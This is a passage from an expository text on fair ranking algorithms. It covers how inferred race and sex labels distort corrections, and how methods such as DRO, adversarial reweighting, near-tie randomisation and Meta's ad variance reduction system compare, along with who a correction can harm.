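*When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson, 2021) tested DetConstSort, a LinkedIn re-ranker that can handle any number of groups, with labels from five inference tools. EthCNN, Ethnicolr and NamePrism guess race from names, Genderize guesses sex from names, and DeepFace guesses both from photographs. The tools that guess race tended to label minorities as white, and DeepFace tended to label women as men.

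The researchers began with simulated lists of 300 people and varied the accuracy of the labels from 10% to 100%. As accuracy fell, group shares drifted further from the target and attention became more unequal. At some levels of accuracy, the corrected list was less fair than the uncorrected one. The lists stayed about as useful to a searcher, so a platform that monitored only usefulness would miss the problem. The real lists in the study are more informative, because the simulated groups were equal in size and had random scores, unlike the scores from a ranker that underrates one group.

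These ranked 3,251 chess players by rating, 3,308 American start-up founders by funding, and 1,115 equestrian athletes. The groups were combinations of race and sex. Crowd workers judged each person's race from a photograph, so some apparent errors by the name-based tools may only mean that a person's name and face suggest different races.

In the chess list, accurate labels let the re-ranker remove most of the advantage of white and Asian men. With inferred labels the results were much worse, and one tool, EthCNN, produced a list less fair than the original. It labelled 15 white men and two Asian men as Hispanic, and three Hispanic men as white. The real Hispanic men ended up with a smaller share of the top places than before the correction. Women also lost attention, because the tools had labelled some highly rated men as women.

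The founders' list was nearly fair before correction. Ghosh and colleagues report that NamePrism labelled three high-ranking Black men as Asian or white, and that the re-ranker compensated by moving two low-ranking Black men almost to the top. The same thing happened to the woman who scores .89, but here the group as a whole ended up over-represented. The corrected rankings of the equestrian list were better on average, but they put Hispanic men at a disadvantage they had not had before.

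Many of these results depend on three or five people, so they are better evidence of how the harm happens than of its usual size. But a larger sample would not remove the errors that arise when a group is a small share of the pool. In a pool of 1,000 candidates, 50 of them Asian, a tool that labels 80% of the Asian candidates and 95% of the others correctly would identify 40 Asian candidates but also label about 48 others as Asian. More than half of the people eligible for the places meant for Asian candidates would then not be Asian, although the tool labels about 94% of the pool correctly.

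Ghosh and colleagues advise developers not to give inferred group labels to a fair-ranking algorithm unless the inferences are extremely accurate. How accurate they need to be depends on what the developers would do instead of using them.

### How much error a correction can tolerate

Olulana, Cachel and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden or Inferred*, compared rankings that used inferred sex with rankings that left sex out. Their data covered law students, basketball players, criminal defendants and Boston Marathon runners, and included everyone's recorded sex. They flipped the labels of a growing share of each sex, from none to all, and measured how evenly the rankings divided exposure.

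The corrections that used inferred sex labels divided exposure more evenly than rankers that ignored sex, up to an error rate of 15% to 20%. Above that, much of the benefit disappeared. The researchers more cautiously recommend inferring sex over ignoring it only for error rates up to about 10%.

Label errors did less damage to re-ranking with DetConstSort than to DELTR, a model trained to reduce gaps in exposure. This is partly due to the experiment's setup, which had only two groups and took the re-ranker's target from the inferred labels. When every label is wrong, the two groups swap labels and targets, so the re-ranker returns the same list it would have produced from perfect labels. At 50% error the labels carry no information about sex, so the correction should do little for either sex. Random errors like these weaken a correction, but the chess list shows that real errors can also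 make it harm a group.

Olulana and colleagues found that label errors can also mislead when nobody has corrected the ranking. An ordinary ranker that used sex as an input had learned to favour one sex, and when the labels were wrong, people of the other sex received some of that advantage. Exposure became more equal at first, but once 30% or more of the labels were wrong, the group that had been ahead fell behind in three of the four datasets.

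They also tried three commercial tools, and how they handled missing answers mattered as much as the tools' accuracy. Namsor mislabelled none of the basketball players but gave no answer for 60% of them. The researchers counted everyone without an answer as a woman, so that no woman would miss out on the correction. As a result, 47% of the players were mislabelled, all of them men.

Sex inferred from first names falls well within the 10% limit, but BISG's estimates of race do not. Even the best language model tested on Florida voters missed nearly a fifth of the Black voters, which is near the upper end of the range where inference still helped. However, Olulana and colleagues tested only sex, with equal error rates in both groups, and the example of 50 Asian candidates suggests that the limit is stricter for small groups.

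More recent results are more encouraging, but they are for classification, in which a model gives each person a yes or a no. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025) compares six corrections on three datasets. With labels that were 75% accurate, all six gave fairer results than no correction. In one test, a model predicted politicians' parties from their tweets. The rate of positive predictions for the worse-off sex was 52% of the other's without a correction, 73% with the best correction that used inferred labels, and 94% with the best that used true ones. The paper recommends at least 75% accuracy, and above 90% for the methods that depend most on labels. Setting a separate cut-off for each group, the method most like re-ranking, was among the most sensitive to label errors.

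A platform should not apply the 75% figure to a ranking, because classification results average over hundreds or thousands of decisions, while one wrong label can change a top five. Classification results also describe groups, so they can miss harm to an individual. The woman who scores .89 lost her place in a list whose group figures were fine.

*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) derives the worst case for classification. If a model selects the same proportion of every labelled group, a true group's selection rate can still differ from the overall rate by as much as the share of its members who have the wrong label, provided that the errors leave the group's size unchanged. If 5% of women have the wrong label and an employer shortlists 10% of applicants, the true rate for women lies between 5% and 15%. If a third of Black applicants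 have the wrong label, the limit is 33 percentage points, so the employer could shortlist no Black applicants and still have equal rates between labelled groups. Real gaps will usually be smaller, but when errors are this common, equal rates between inferred groups are weak evidence of equal rates between true groups.

### Ranking with probabilities

The software that took the woman who scores .89 for a man may have been only 55% sure. Mehrotra and Vishnoi designed a ranking method that keeps this information. It counts her as .45 of a woman and .55 of a man, and it works like this:

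1. Estimate each candidate's probability of belonging to each group.
2. Add up the probabilities of the people in the top k to get the expected number from each group.
3. Limit that number at every k, with some allowance for chance:

   expected number in the top k ≤ limit × (1 + allowance)

4. Find the most useful ranking that stays within these limits.

Some allowance is unavoidable. If every candidate is equally likely to be a man or a woman, the top two will be of the same sex half the time, whatever order the platform chooses. Chance matters less in longer lists. The top ten would usually contain between two and eight women, and the top 100 between 40 and 60. As a share of the limit, the allowance therefore shrinks in proportion to one over the limit's square root. Mehrotra and Vishnoi prove that no method can guarantee a much smaller allowance.

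In return, the platform gets a guarantee that, with a probability it chooses, such as 95%, every group stays within its limit plus a known margin at every rank. The list is also at least as useful as any other that keeps to a somewhat smaller margin. Finding the best list exactly can take too long, so in practice the method uses a faster approximation with a slightly weaker guarantee.

The guarantee has little practical value for short lists. In the ten-person example, the formula from the proof gives an allowance so large that the limits would not rule out any order. Mehrotra and Vishnoi used a far smaller allowance in their experiments, which worked well but is not covered by the proof. The case for using the method on a first page of results therefore rests on those experiments.

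The goal in the experiments was equal representation, and each list received a fairness score from 0 to 1, where 1 is fairest. The first experiment used artificial data in which 40% of the people labelled as minority members were mislabelled, compared with 10% of those labelled as majority members. The new method scored .81 and an uncorrected ranking .75. Three existing methods, including DetGreedy, scored .68 or less when set to aim for near-equal numbers, so their corrections made the ranking less fair than leaving it uncorrected. On image search results for occupations, the new method scored .81 and the three existing methods at most .77.

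On Ghosh and colleagues' chess data, the new method scored .67 and the three existing methods about .61, and this time all four beat the uncorrected list. The results probably differ from the earlier study's because Mehrotra and Vishnoi wanted equal numbers from four groups in a pool that was 82% white. That target is so far from the original order that even rough labels helped.

Using probabilities reduces the harm to the woman who scores .89 but does not remove it. She counts less toward the men's limit than a man would, so the method is more likely to place her high, but a woman whose name is unambiguous still has an advantage over her.

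A year earlier, Ghosh and colleagues had raised two objections to methods that allow for uncertain labels. The first was that such methods are fair only on average over many rankings, which might be acceptable for online dating but not for searching résumés. Mehrotra and Vishnoi partly answer this by limiting how far a single list is likely to stray from fairness. The second was that a platform may be unable to find out how often its labels are wrong for each group, and Mehrotra and Vishnoi's method still needs that information.

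### When errors cluster

The guarantee assumes that the probabilities are correct and that errors are independent, meaning that a wrong label for one person doesn't change the chance of a wrong label for another. Both assumptions hold when a platform scrambles known labels at random to protect privacy, as LinkedIn does with its survey answers, but neither is safe to make when labels are inferred from names.

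In the experiments, the probabilities were often badly wrong. Of the chess players whom the software gave more than a 75% chance of being non-white men, only 31% were. The new method still did better than the others, so it can work with somewhat inaccurate probabilities, although its guarantee no longer holds.

Clustered errors are harder to detect. For example, Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in the United States. In a search for Italian-speaking accountants, a tool trained on American names will probably mislabel most of the Andreas as women, and the correction will then give them places meant for women.

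Suppose a tool mislabels 10% of people on average. If its errors are independent, a top 100 will contain 20 or more wrong labels about 0.2% of the time. Now suppose the 100 people fall into ten sets of ten with similar names, and the tool gets each set entirely right or entirely wrong. The average is still ten errors, but there will be 20 or more about 26% of the time. An allowance for wrong labels that assumes independent errors would be much too small.

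There is good evidence that errors in race labels are concentrated in particular groups. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, compared surname-based estimates with the race that voters reported in six American states. The estimates were less accurate for Asian and Hispanic women, particularly those who shared a surname with a partner of another race. In North Carolina, using maiden names made the estimates up to four times as accurate for women who had married someone of another race. Because these women also differed politically from other women of their race, standard methods nearly doubled the estimated gap in party support between Asian men and women. The study covered voters, but a hiring platform that infers race from surnames would mislabel the same groups of women.

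If the software mislabels a woman because of her name, it repeats the error in every search, so her losses do not average out as they would if errors were random in each search. Asking her gender would solve the problem, and Ghosh and colleagues suggest collecting labels instead of inferring them. They add that if people are reluctant to give this information, or someone could misuse it, designers should consider whether to rank people by algorithm at all.

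## Correcting disparities without labelling individuals

A platform may have no reliable group labels, or may be barred from using them when it ranks people. It can still try to reduce a disparity by training its model differently, randomising the order of near-ties, changing the ranker's inputs, or adjusting the totals for whole groups. None of these methods gives a candidate a place because of their own group label.

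### Training for the people a model serves worst

Ordinary training minimizes a model's average error. If a group makes up 10% of the data, errors on its members count for only a tenth of the average, so a model can do well overall and badly for them. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) argue in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* that this can get worse over time, because people who get poor results leave and the company then trains the next version on even less data about them. In one simulation, two groups began with equal numbers and similar accuracy, but after 500 rounds one had almost no members left.

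Their remedy is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Instead of the average error for the actual mix of users, it minimises the average error for the worst mix within a certain distance of the actual one:

minimise (largest average error over all mixes within distance r), where r = (1/α − 1)²

The company chooses α, the size of the smallest group it wants to protect. It doesn't have to identify the group's members, because the range of mixes is wide enough to include one made up entirely of them. In practice, this works like ordinary training, except that people whose error is below a threshold don't count and people above it count by the square of the excess.

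For example, suppose model A has an error of .10 for 90 people and .60 for the other ten, while model B has an error of .20 for everyone. Ordinary training selects A because its average error is lower, at .15. With α at 10%, DRO scores each model by its average error on the 10% of people for whom it does worst. A scores .60 and B scores .20, so DRO selects B, whatever the ten people have in common.

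Hashimoto and colleagues tested DRO on software that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained the software on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, and 1,000 online workers used it to copy out tweets. In a simulation based on the workers' ratings, DRO raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5. The share of that dialect's users who would keep using the software rose from 70% to 85%, while the majority did slightly worse.

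The ten people in the example may have nothing in common except bad records. If ten of 100 recorded outcomes are wrong, a good model will have large errors on those ten, and DRO will distort the model to fit the mistakes. Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for loans or admissions, partly because the people it protects may not match the groups known to suffer discrimination.

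Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, try to avoid fitting noise. They train two models against each other. One, the learner, makes the predictions. The other, the adversary, gives each person in the training data a weight based on their features and recorded outcome:

minimise over learners, maximise over adversaries: sum of (weight × error)

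Each person's weight is 1 plus the ratio of the adversary's output for that person to its average output, so everyone has some weight. The adversary is a very simple model, so it can raise the weights of people who share a pattern, such as those with an employment gap who were good hires, but it can't easily pick out scattered individuals.

Within each group, the researchers measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. They then looked at the group with the lowest AUC.

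| Data | Ordinary training | DRO | Adversarial reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | .867 | .843 | .881 |
| Law school admissions | .790 | .638 | .798 |
| Criminal defendants (COMPAS) | .674 | .572 | .658 |

Adversarial reweighting helped on the first two datasets, where it also did better for this group than reweighting people by their true group. Lahoti and colleagues suggest that it failed on the third because the recorded outcomes are unreliable and the other data are weak predictors of race. A simple model guessed race correctly 61% of the time, compared with 90% and 94% for the other two datasets. The method therefore depends on the proxies that make group-blind ranking less neutral than it looks.

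These results are weaker evidence about rankings than they seem, because an AUC calculated within a group measures only how well the model orders that group's members among themselves. A ranker could order the women perfectly and the men perfectly and still put every woman below every man. Subtracting .035 from every woman's score in the example list would not change either group's AUC.

Both methods also measure error against recorded outcomes. If recruiters have passed over qualified women and a ranker accurately predicts that they will continue to do so, its measured errors for women will be small and neither method will correct the bias.

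### Randomising near-ties

In the example list, the man who scores .90 always ranks above the woman who scores .89, although a gap of .01 may mean nothing. In *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021) argue that this is unfair because the platform doesn't know who is better. If the evidence gives someone a 40% chance of belonging in the top five, they should appear there 40% of the time.

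The simplest method that achieves this treats each score as a range of possible values. For every search, the platform draws one value from each candidate's range and sorts the candidates by those values. Singh and colleagues also describe a weaker version that guarantees each person a chosen fraction of their fair chance. With the fraction at 0.8, the person in the last paragraph would reach the top five at least 32% of the time. A linear program, like the one Singh and Joachims used to equalise exposure, then finds the most useful rankings that meet this guarantee.

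The effect on a near-tie depends on the size of the errors in the scores. The table shows this effect when only the man who scores .90 and the woman who scores .89 can trade places, and their errors are independent and normally distributed.

| Standard deviation of the error in each score | Man ranks higher | Man's average exposure | Woman's average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% of searches | .431 | .387 |
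| .005 | 92% | .427 | .390 |
| .05 | 56% | .411 | .406 |

Shuffling near-ties affects the groups more when more people have similar scores. If the platform could not tell apart the six people who score between .91 and .86, and shuffled them, the women's shortfall in average exposure would fall from 38% to 30%. If it could not tell apart the top eight, and shuffled them, the shortfall would fall to 4%. The method uses no group labels, and the women gain only because several of them ranked just below men with similar scores. Where women's scores are far lower, it does almost nothing for them.

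The method seems to reduce ranking quality only slightly for searchers. When Singh and colleagues applied it to movie ratings, quality fell by less than one percentage point on a standard measure, and by at most 2% in the harshest settings they tried. They also gave fairer rankings to half the users of a paper recommendation system at a 2020 conference, and again concluded that the loss was small. Movies and papers are low-stakes, though, and the same ones appear in many people's lists.

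A job opening usually arises once. If two equally good candidates compete for one interview, a coin toss gives them an equal chance, but only one gets the interview. Nobody can check afterwards that a single toss was honest, whereas statistics can reveal cheating over thousands of searches. Singh and colleagues reply that choosing a grade average of 3.91 over 3.90 is also close to random, though easier to defend.

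*Stability and Multigroup Fairness in Ranking with Uncertain Predictions* (Devic, Korolova and colleagues, 2024) studies a family of such methods, which turn uncertain predictions into probabilities for each possible order. The methods' guarantees fall between fairness to groups and fairness to individuals. The rankings are also stable, so a small change in a prediction shifts the probabilities slightly instead of swapping two people outright. *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (2025) proposes reporting a set of plausible answers instead of drawing one at random. This seems better for a single vacancy, since a recruiter could see, for example, that six candidates are effectively tied and read all six profiles.

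Randomising does not help if the scores are biased and the platform underestimates their error. A ranker that subtracts .035 from every woman's score, with an error range of .005 around the result, will keep women too low in nearly every draw. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) addresses another problem, that uncertainty may differ between groups. A ranker trained mostly on data about men usually produces more uncertain scores for women.

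Singh and colleagues give an extreme example. A job portal recommends one person. It knows that one majority candidate is good and that one of, say, ten minority candidates is slightly better, but not which one. An ordinary ranker recommends the majority candidate every time. Under the fair rule, each minority candidate gets the recommendation 10% of the time, so the employer gets a suitable person only one time in ten. This is bad for the employer, but the portal's ignorance now harms the portal instead of the minority candidates, which gives it a strong reason to learn more about them.

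### Changing what goes into the ranker

Some disparities begin before the ranker scores anyone. In an earlier version of the example, six women and six men could do the job, but a filter on employment gaps removed two women who had taken parental leave. Suppose those two would have scored .94 and .92. With the filter on, DetGreedy puts the women who score .89 and .87 in the top five, and women's Skew@5 is zero. With the filter off, ordinary sorting puts those two, the highest-scoring women, second and fourth. The top five still contains two women, but its average score rises from .91 to .93.

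Women now make up half the pool, so their Skew@5 is -0.22. Re-ranking had hidden the problem by meeting a target that the filter had lowered. Re-ranking can also hide disparities when the retrieval step misses people, for instance because they describe their skills in unusual words.

A platform can also change the outcome that its model predicts. Training a ranker on how people performed after being hired, instead of on whom recruiters contacted, could remove the bias that comes from recruiters' choices, much as predicting chronic conditions instead of medical spending removed a source of bias in the health care algorithm that Kim describes. But performance records exist only for people who were hired, and managers' ratings may be biased too.

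Singh and colleagues recommend stating such judgements openly. For example, an admissions officer might think that private tutoring inflates wealthy applicants' test scores. They would have the officer write down how likely each level of ability is, given an applicant's score and wealth, and derive the ranking from those probabilities instead of subtracting points from wealthy applicants' scores. Other people can then dispute the assumption. Because this method uses wealth instead of a protected attribute, it would also help a poor white applicant.

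The third change is to drop features that reveal a lot about sex or race and little about the job, such as hobbies. This reduces accuracy only slightly, but the remaining proxies can reproduce the disparity, so it works best when a few weakly relevant features have large weights.

Finding these features without labels is difficult. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for incomplete group data. It describes a screening method that flags features closely related to the outcome, on the theory that these split people into groups with different results. In many jobs, this method would flag years of experience and any other good predictor. Labels for a sample of people would let engineers check which features differ by group and how much each one helps predict the outcome.

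There is legal demand for this kind of work. In *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025), Chien, Zink and Chen examined 15 American enforcement actions, including lawsuits and complaints to regulators. Two of the five research gaps they identified were how to find an equally accurate but less discriminatory algorithm, and how to deal with bias that cascades through algorithms.

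Changing the inputs addresses the source of a disparity when that source is a filter, a biased outcome or a badly measured feature. If the scores are accurate and the gap comes from unequal schooling, changing the inputs can't close it. Re-ranking in that case is a choice to offset an injustice that happened elsewhere, not a way of masking an error.

### Steering group totals: Meta's housing adverts

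Meta built its Variance Reduction System under its 2022 settlement with the Justice Department. The system changes who sees housing adverts in the United States without giving the program that adjusts delivery any individual's group label. "Variance" means the difference between the demographic makeup of the people who could have seen an advert and that of the people who did. If half the eligible audience are women but women get 40% of the views, the variance for sex is 10%.

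The system works in a loop:

1. When enough people have seen an advert, Meta adds up the views by sex and by estimated race. The race estimates come from surnames and neighbourhoods.
2. It adds random noise to the totals, which makes it hard to work out any one person's group from them.
3. It compares the noisy totals with the mix of the eligible audience.
4. Whenever the advert competes for a space on someone's screen, a program called the controller decides whether to raise its bid.
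5. Meta updates the totals and repeats the process.

Adverts compete in an automatic auction, and *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the formula for a housing advert's bid:

total bid = advertiser's bid × multiplier + quality bid

Suppose an advertiser bids 2.00 for a housing advert, and the quality bid, Meta's allowance for how good the advert is, adds 0.50. The total of 2.50 loses to a rival at 3.20. Multiplying the advertiser's bid by 1.5 raises the total to 3.50, and the housing advert wins. Meta uses one fixed multiplier for every advert whose bid it raises, set at a level that would have won about 40% of past auctions. The paper also describes lowering bids, with a multiplier that would put an advert last about 85% of the time.

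The noise makes adverts with small audiences hard to correct, because an error of 20 views hardly matters in a total of 1,000 but would make a total of 50 useless. The system also still takes account of groups, even though it doesn't label individuals. To increase the share of women among viewers, the controller has to raise bids in auctions where the viewer is more likely to be a woman, or raise them so widely that the advert reaches nearly everyone eligible. The first approach relies on proxies, and the second makes the advert cost more.

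*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the system by running 36 pairs of adverts, with the system on for one advert in each pair and off for the other. The system generally reduced variance on the measures agreed in the settlement. Without it, the variance for race was above 10% in all 18 race comparisons. But each showing of an advert cost more with the system on, so the same budget bought fewer showings. A narrower gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that more people from the disadvantaged group saw the advert.

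It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running since June 2026, when court oversight of the settlement was due to end.

A hiring platform would find this harder to copy. An advert may appear thousands of times, so an advertising platform can correct its audience along the way, while a recruiter's search may happen only once. The hiring platform could still track totals across all searches for accountants, for example, and adjust the ranker until those totals reach a target. Without individual labels, it would have to move people up because their features resemble those of the group, as the yoga bonus did to the disadvantage of the highest-scoring woman.

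### How the methods compare

Among fairness methods that don't use labels, the best side-by-side test covers only those that protect whoever does worst. In *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023) compared 14 ways of training a model to give yes-or-no answers. Two ignored fairness, ten used labels for sex, and the other two were DRO and adversarial reweighting. The researchers ran each method ten times on four datasets covering health insurance, employment, law school admissions and hospital readmissions. They measured fairness by how far the rates of correct and mistaken yes answers differed between men and women.

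Adversarial reweighting was one of the four methods that did consistently well. Ghosh and colleagues judged it comparable to methods that use group labels on three of the four datasets, although it did not equalise the results for men and women on the employment data. DRO was less reliable, and its accuracy varied widely between runs on two datasets.

The researchers then flipped a growing share of the sex labels, from 10% to 90%. As expected, this had little effect on adversarial reweighting. More surprisingly, two ordinary methods that use the labels also held up well, so unreliable labels are sometimes still worth using. But the study covered only sex and random errors, and it did not test rankings.

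Wang and colleagues are more cautious in their survey. They conclude that methods focused on the worst results can't guarantee fairness for any particular group, and that improving those results doesn't necessarily narrow the gaps between groups, although some studies have found that it does. They also criticise the tests, in which researchers usually delete labels from complete data, because the deletions may not reflect who really declines to answer.

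Guessing people's groups and using only the confident guesses is a middle course. Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2023), in *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, found that training with guessed labels gave a worse balance of fairness and accuracy than training with true ones. Applying the fairness rule only to people whose group the software had guessed confidently gave a much better balance, and in most of their tests it beat using true labels for everyone. This method assigns groups to individuals only during training, so a candidate's place in the ranking doesn't depend on a guess about them.

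| Approach | Works best when | Main weakness | Group labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRO | A sizeable group gets poor predictions | Fits errors in the data | For checking |
| Adversarial reweighting | Other features reveal the group | Accepts biased outcomes as correct | For checking |
| Randomising near-ties | Scores are close, and searches repeat | Keeps any bias in the scores | For checking |
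| Changing the inputs | The disparity has a known, fixable source | The source may be hard to find | For finding the source and checking |
| Steering totals | The same item appears thousands of times | Raises costs and may rely on proxies | Continuously, as noisy totals |

The evidence is strongest for Meta's system, because outsiders tested it in live use, but it covers adverts rather than people. For a hiring platform, changing the inputs is the most promising approach wherever the platform can identify a fixable source of the disparity. It helps the people who were ranked unfairly and, if the diagnosis is right, also makes the ranking more accurate. Randomising near-ties is a reasonable addition for large platforms. DRO and adversarial reweighting are harder to recommend for hiring, where biased outcomes are a central worry.

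None of these methods removes the need for group labels. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that without group data, it is difficult to tell whether a method like theirs has worked in a real application. Ghosh and colleagues add that a method can pass its tests and then get worse after launch as its users change, and that noticing this also takes group data. For every approach except steering totals, though, a platform can run these checks with group labels from a sample of volunteers.

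## Who can be harmed by a correction

A ranking of fixed length has a fixed amount of exposure to share out. Ten places carry a total weight of 4.54 whoever fills them, so one candidate's gain is always someone else's loss. With correct labels, DetGreedy moves about .167 of that total from men to women in the example list:

| Candidate | Rank before | Rank after | Change in exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
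| Man, .91 | 3 | 4 | -.069 |
| Man, .90 | 4 | 6 | -.075 |
| Man, .88 | 6 | 7 | -.023 |
| Woman, .89 | 5 | 3 | +.113 |
| Woman, .87 | 7 | 5 | +.054 |
| The other three men and two women | – | Same as before | 0 |

The two highest-scoring women get the whole gain. The other two women are no better off, although their group's average has risen. The size of the transfer also depends on how far recruiters read. If a recruiter stops after five profiles, the transfer is .500 instead of .167. Most of the loss then falls on the man who scores .90, whose exposure drops from .431 to zero, and most of the gain goes to the woman who scores .87, whose exposure rises from zero to .387.

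The men's losses are an intended transfer, because no platform can raise women's exposure in a fixed list without lowering men's. Whether the transfer is fair to them depends on the reason for the correction, and a platform that cannot justify it has to shrink it or give it up. Other losses are defects, which the correction's purpose does not require and a better design could avoid or reduce. The platform should repair these even if everyone agrees that the transfer is justified.

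### Groups the correction does not track

DetGreedy uses only scores and sex, so it doesn't limit which men move down. Suppose the men who score .90 and .88 are the only candidates over 55. Before the correction, one of them is in the top five, which matches older candidates' 20% share of the pool. After it, neither is in the top five, and their average exposure is 12% lower. A platform that records only sex would still consider the correction a success, because women's Skew@5 is zero.

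Correcting a ranking for gender can lower the rank of older candidates, a group the correction does not track. These losses would be small and would partly cancel out if older candidates were spread evenly among the men and women in every search. They build up when the untracked group overlaps little with the group the correction helps. In an occupation that women entered recently, for example, most older candidates are men, so the women who move up will often pass an older man.

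*Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2023) found that, in models that give yes-or-no answers, correcting for one protected attribute could make results less fair for another that the correction left out. This happened less often the more the two disadvantages overlapped in the same people. One cause was that balancing the training data for one attribute, as the Fair-SMOTE method does, can leave the data more unbalanced for others. The study did not cover rankings, where a correction for one group can harm another more directly because the number of places is fixed.

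The loss to older candidates is a defect, since the platform meant to move exposure from men to women, not from old to young. The platform could add a minimum for older candidates, but it would need everyone's age, and the two sets of minimums can interact badly. Disabled candidates are harder to protect this way, because many do not tell employers or platforms about a disability.

### Subgroups hidden inside a corrected total

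A group's total can be on target while part of the group does badly. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), Kearns and colleagues called this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to favour one party.

Suppose 40 people match a search, ten each of white men, white women, Black men and Black women. The platform corrects for both sex and race, so half of the top ten must be women and half must be Black. This list passes:

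| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Black | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Skew@10 is zero for women and for Black candidates, but Black women make up a quarter of the pool and hold one of the top ten places, a skew of -0.92. White men have the same shortfall, which is unavoidable when both totals are on target and the four groups are equal in size. If a platform corrected only for sex, white men would not need to have the same shortfall as Black women, and all five women in its top ten could be white.

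*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes work published in 2019 in which, in practice, several standard corrections often satisfied their constraints for each attribute separately but left large gaps for combinations of attributes. These included corrections applied after a model has made its predictions.

Giving each combination its own minimum becomes impractical as attributes are added, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Six attributes with two values each produce 64 subgroups, and a first page of 25 results cannot include someone from every one. Kearns and colleagues proposed a different repair for models that make yes-or-no predictions. They set up training as a game between a learner, which fits the model to make useful predictions, and an auditor, which searches for the subgroup that the current model treats worst. The learner then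 adjusts the model to improve results for that subgroup, and the auditor searches again. The auditor's search can be extremely slow in the worst case, although ordinary machine learning methods usually do it well enough.

### Different bars for different people

Before the correction, anyone who scored at least .89 was in the top five. Afterwards, a woman needed .87 and a man needed .91. The cutoffs differ because the correction moved places from men to women. Within each sex, DetGreedy keeps candidates in score order.

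That protection can disappear when a platform corrects for two attributes at once. Yang, Gkatzelis and Stoyanovich (2019), in *Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints*, illustrate this with 12 candidates for a committee of four:

| | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | A (99), B (98) | E (91), F (91) | I (87), J (87) |
| Women | C (96), D (95) | G (90), H (89) | K (86), L (83) |

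The committee must have two men, two women and at least one person of each race. The committee with the highest total score under these rules is A, B, G and K, with 373. It includes the two highest-scoring men but leaves out the two highest-scoring women, C and D, in favor of women who score 90 and 86. It also leaves out the highest-scoring Black and Asian candidates.

This happens because G and K each satisfy two rules while using one place. A Black woman counts towards both the women's minimum and the Black minimum, so choosing her frees a place for another high-scoring white man. This harms the strongest women, who are white, and the strongest Black and Asian candidates, who are men. A recruiter who compares the white men with the women chosen would also underestimate the women available.

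A committee of A, C, E and K would total 372, only one point less, and would include the best man, woman, white candidate and Black candidate. No committee avoids the problem completely, because taking the best two women would fill both white places and exclude both A and B. So the rules make some of the unfairness unavoidable, but the rest could be removed by lowering the total by one point.

Yang and colleagues measure the unfairness within a group by dividing the lowest score accepted from the group by the highest score rejected. For women this is 86/96, or .90, in the first committee and 86/95, or .91, in the second. The ratio hardly changes because it includes only one rejected woman. Their other measure is calculated for each person chosen from the group. It adds up the scores of the chosen members who did at least as well as that person, then divides by the total for all members who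 did at least as well, chosen or not. The lowest result for women rises from .32 in the first committee to .40 in the second.

They then ran their method on 5,110 people from an American survey of medical care, scoring each person by their number of medical visits. The list had to reflect eight racial groups and two age groups at every rank. For some groups the first measure fell below .1, meaning the method had chosen someone with less than a tenth of the score of a rejected person from the same group. Young people and American Indians, whose scores were lower on average, fared worst. Medical visits don't measure merit, so the experiment is better evidence about the method's arithmetic than about its effects in hiring.

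Yang and colleagues reduced the imbalance by raising the worst-treated group's fairness figure as far as possible, then the next worst, and so on. The diversity rules had already cut the list's total score by 28% to 34%, and balancing cut it by a further 1% to 7%. Balancing spread the unfairness among groups without ending it, since white people's figure fell considerably on one measure. The calculation took up to a few minutes, which is fine for appointing a committee but too slow for a live search.

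### Levelling down

Levelling down narrows a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. This cannot happen in a fixed list if only exposure is counted, because women gain all the exposure that men lose. It can happen when a correction reduces total attention, for instance if recruiters find the new list less useful and read less of it. LinkedIn saw no such drop in messages in a 2018 test, but that was a single test on one kind of search.

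Meta's system for housing adverts is different, because its corrections make each showing more expensive. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* includes six pairs of tests with a picture of a hair product, which the researchers expected to attract mostly Black women. Switching the system on reduced the number of Black people and the number of women who saw the advert. The system worked as intended, since these viewers were over-represented, but its symmetrical rule reduced reach for groups that housing corrections usually aim to help. In another comparison, one group lost a lot of reach and the other did not gain a matching amount.

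Philosophers have long objected to equality as a goal because it can favour levelling down, since it seems perverse to call an outcome better when it is better for nobody. Mittelstadt and colleagues apply this objection to fairness research. They think researchers rarely take the measurements needed to justify the losses from levelling down, and they propose "levelling up", which requires each group to reach an acceptable minimum.

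*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that a rule can level down even if it compares groups by the share of people above a minimum. For example, if 40% of men and 25% of women get at least one message from a recruiter each month, a rule requiring equal shares would accept 20% for both, which leaves both groups worse off. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests also setting a separate baseline for each group, below which the group may not fall.

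A rule that no group may fall below a baseline works for goods that can grow, such as accurate diagnoses. In a ranking, its effect depends on the men's baseline. If the baseline is men's present exposure, the rule forbids every correction, because the women's .167 can come only from men. A baseline of 90% of the present level would allow DetGreedy's list, in which men's average exposure falls by 5%. By choosing the baseline, the platform decides how large a transfer is acceptable.

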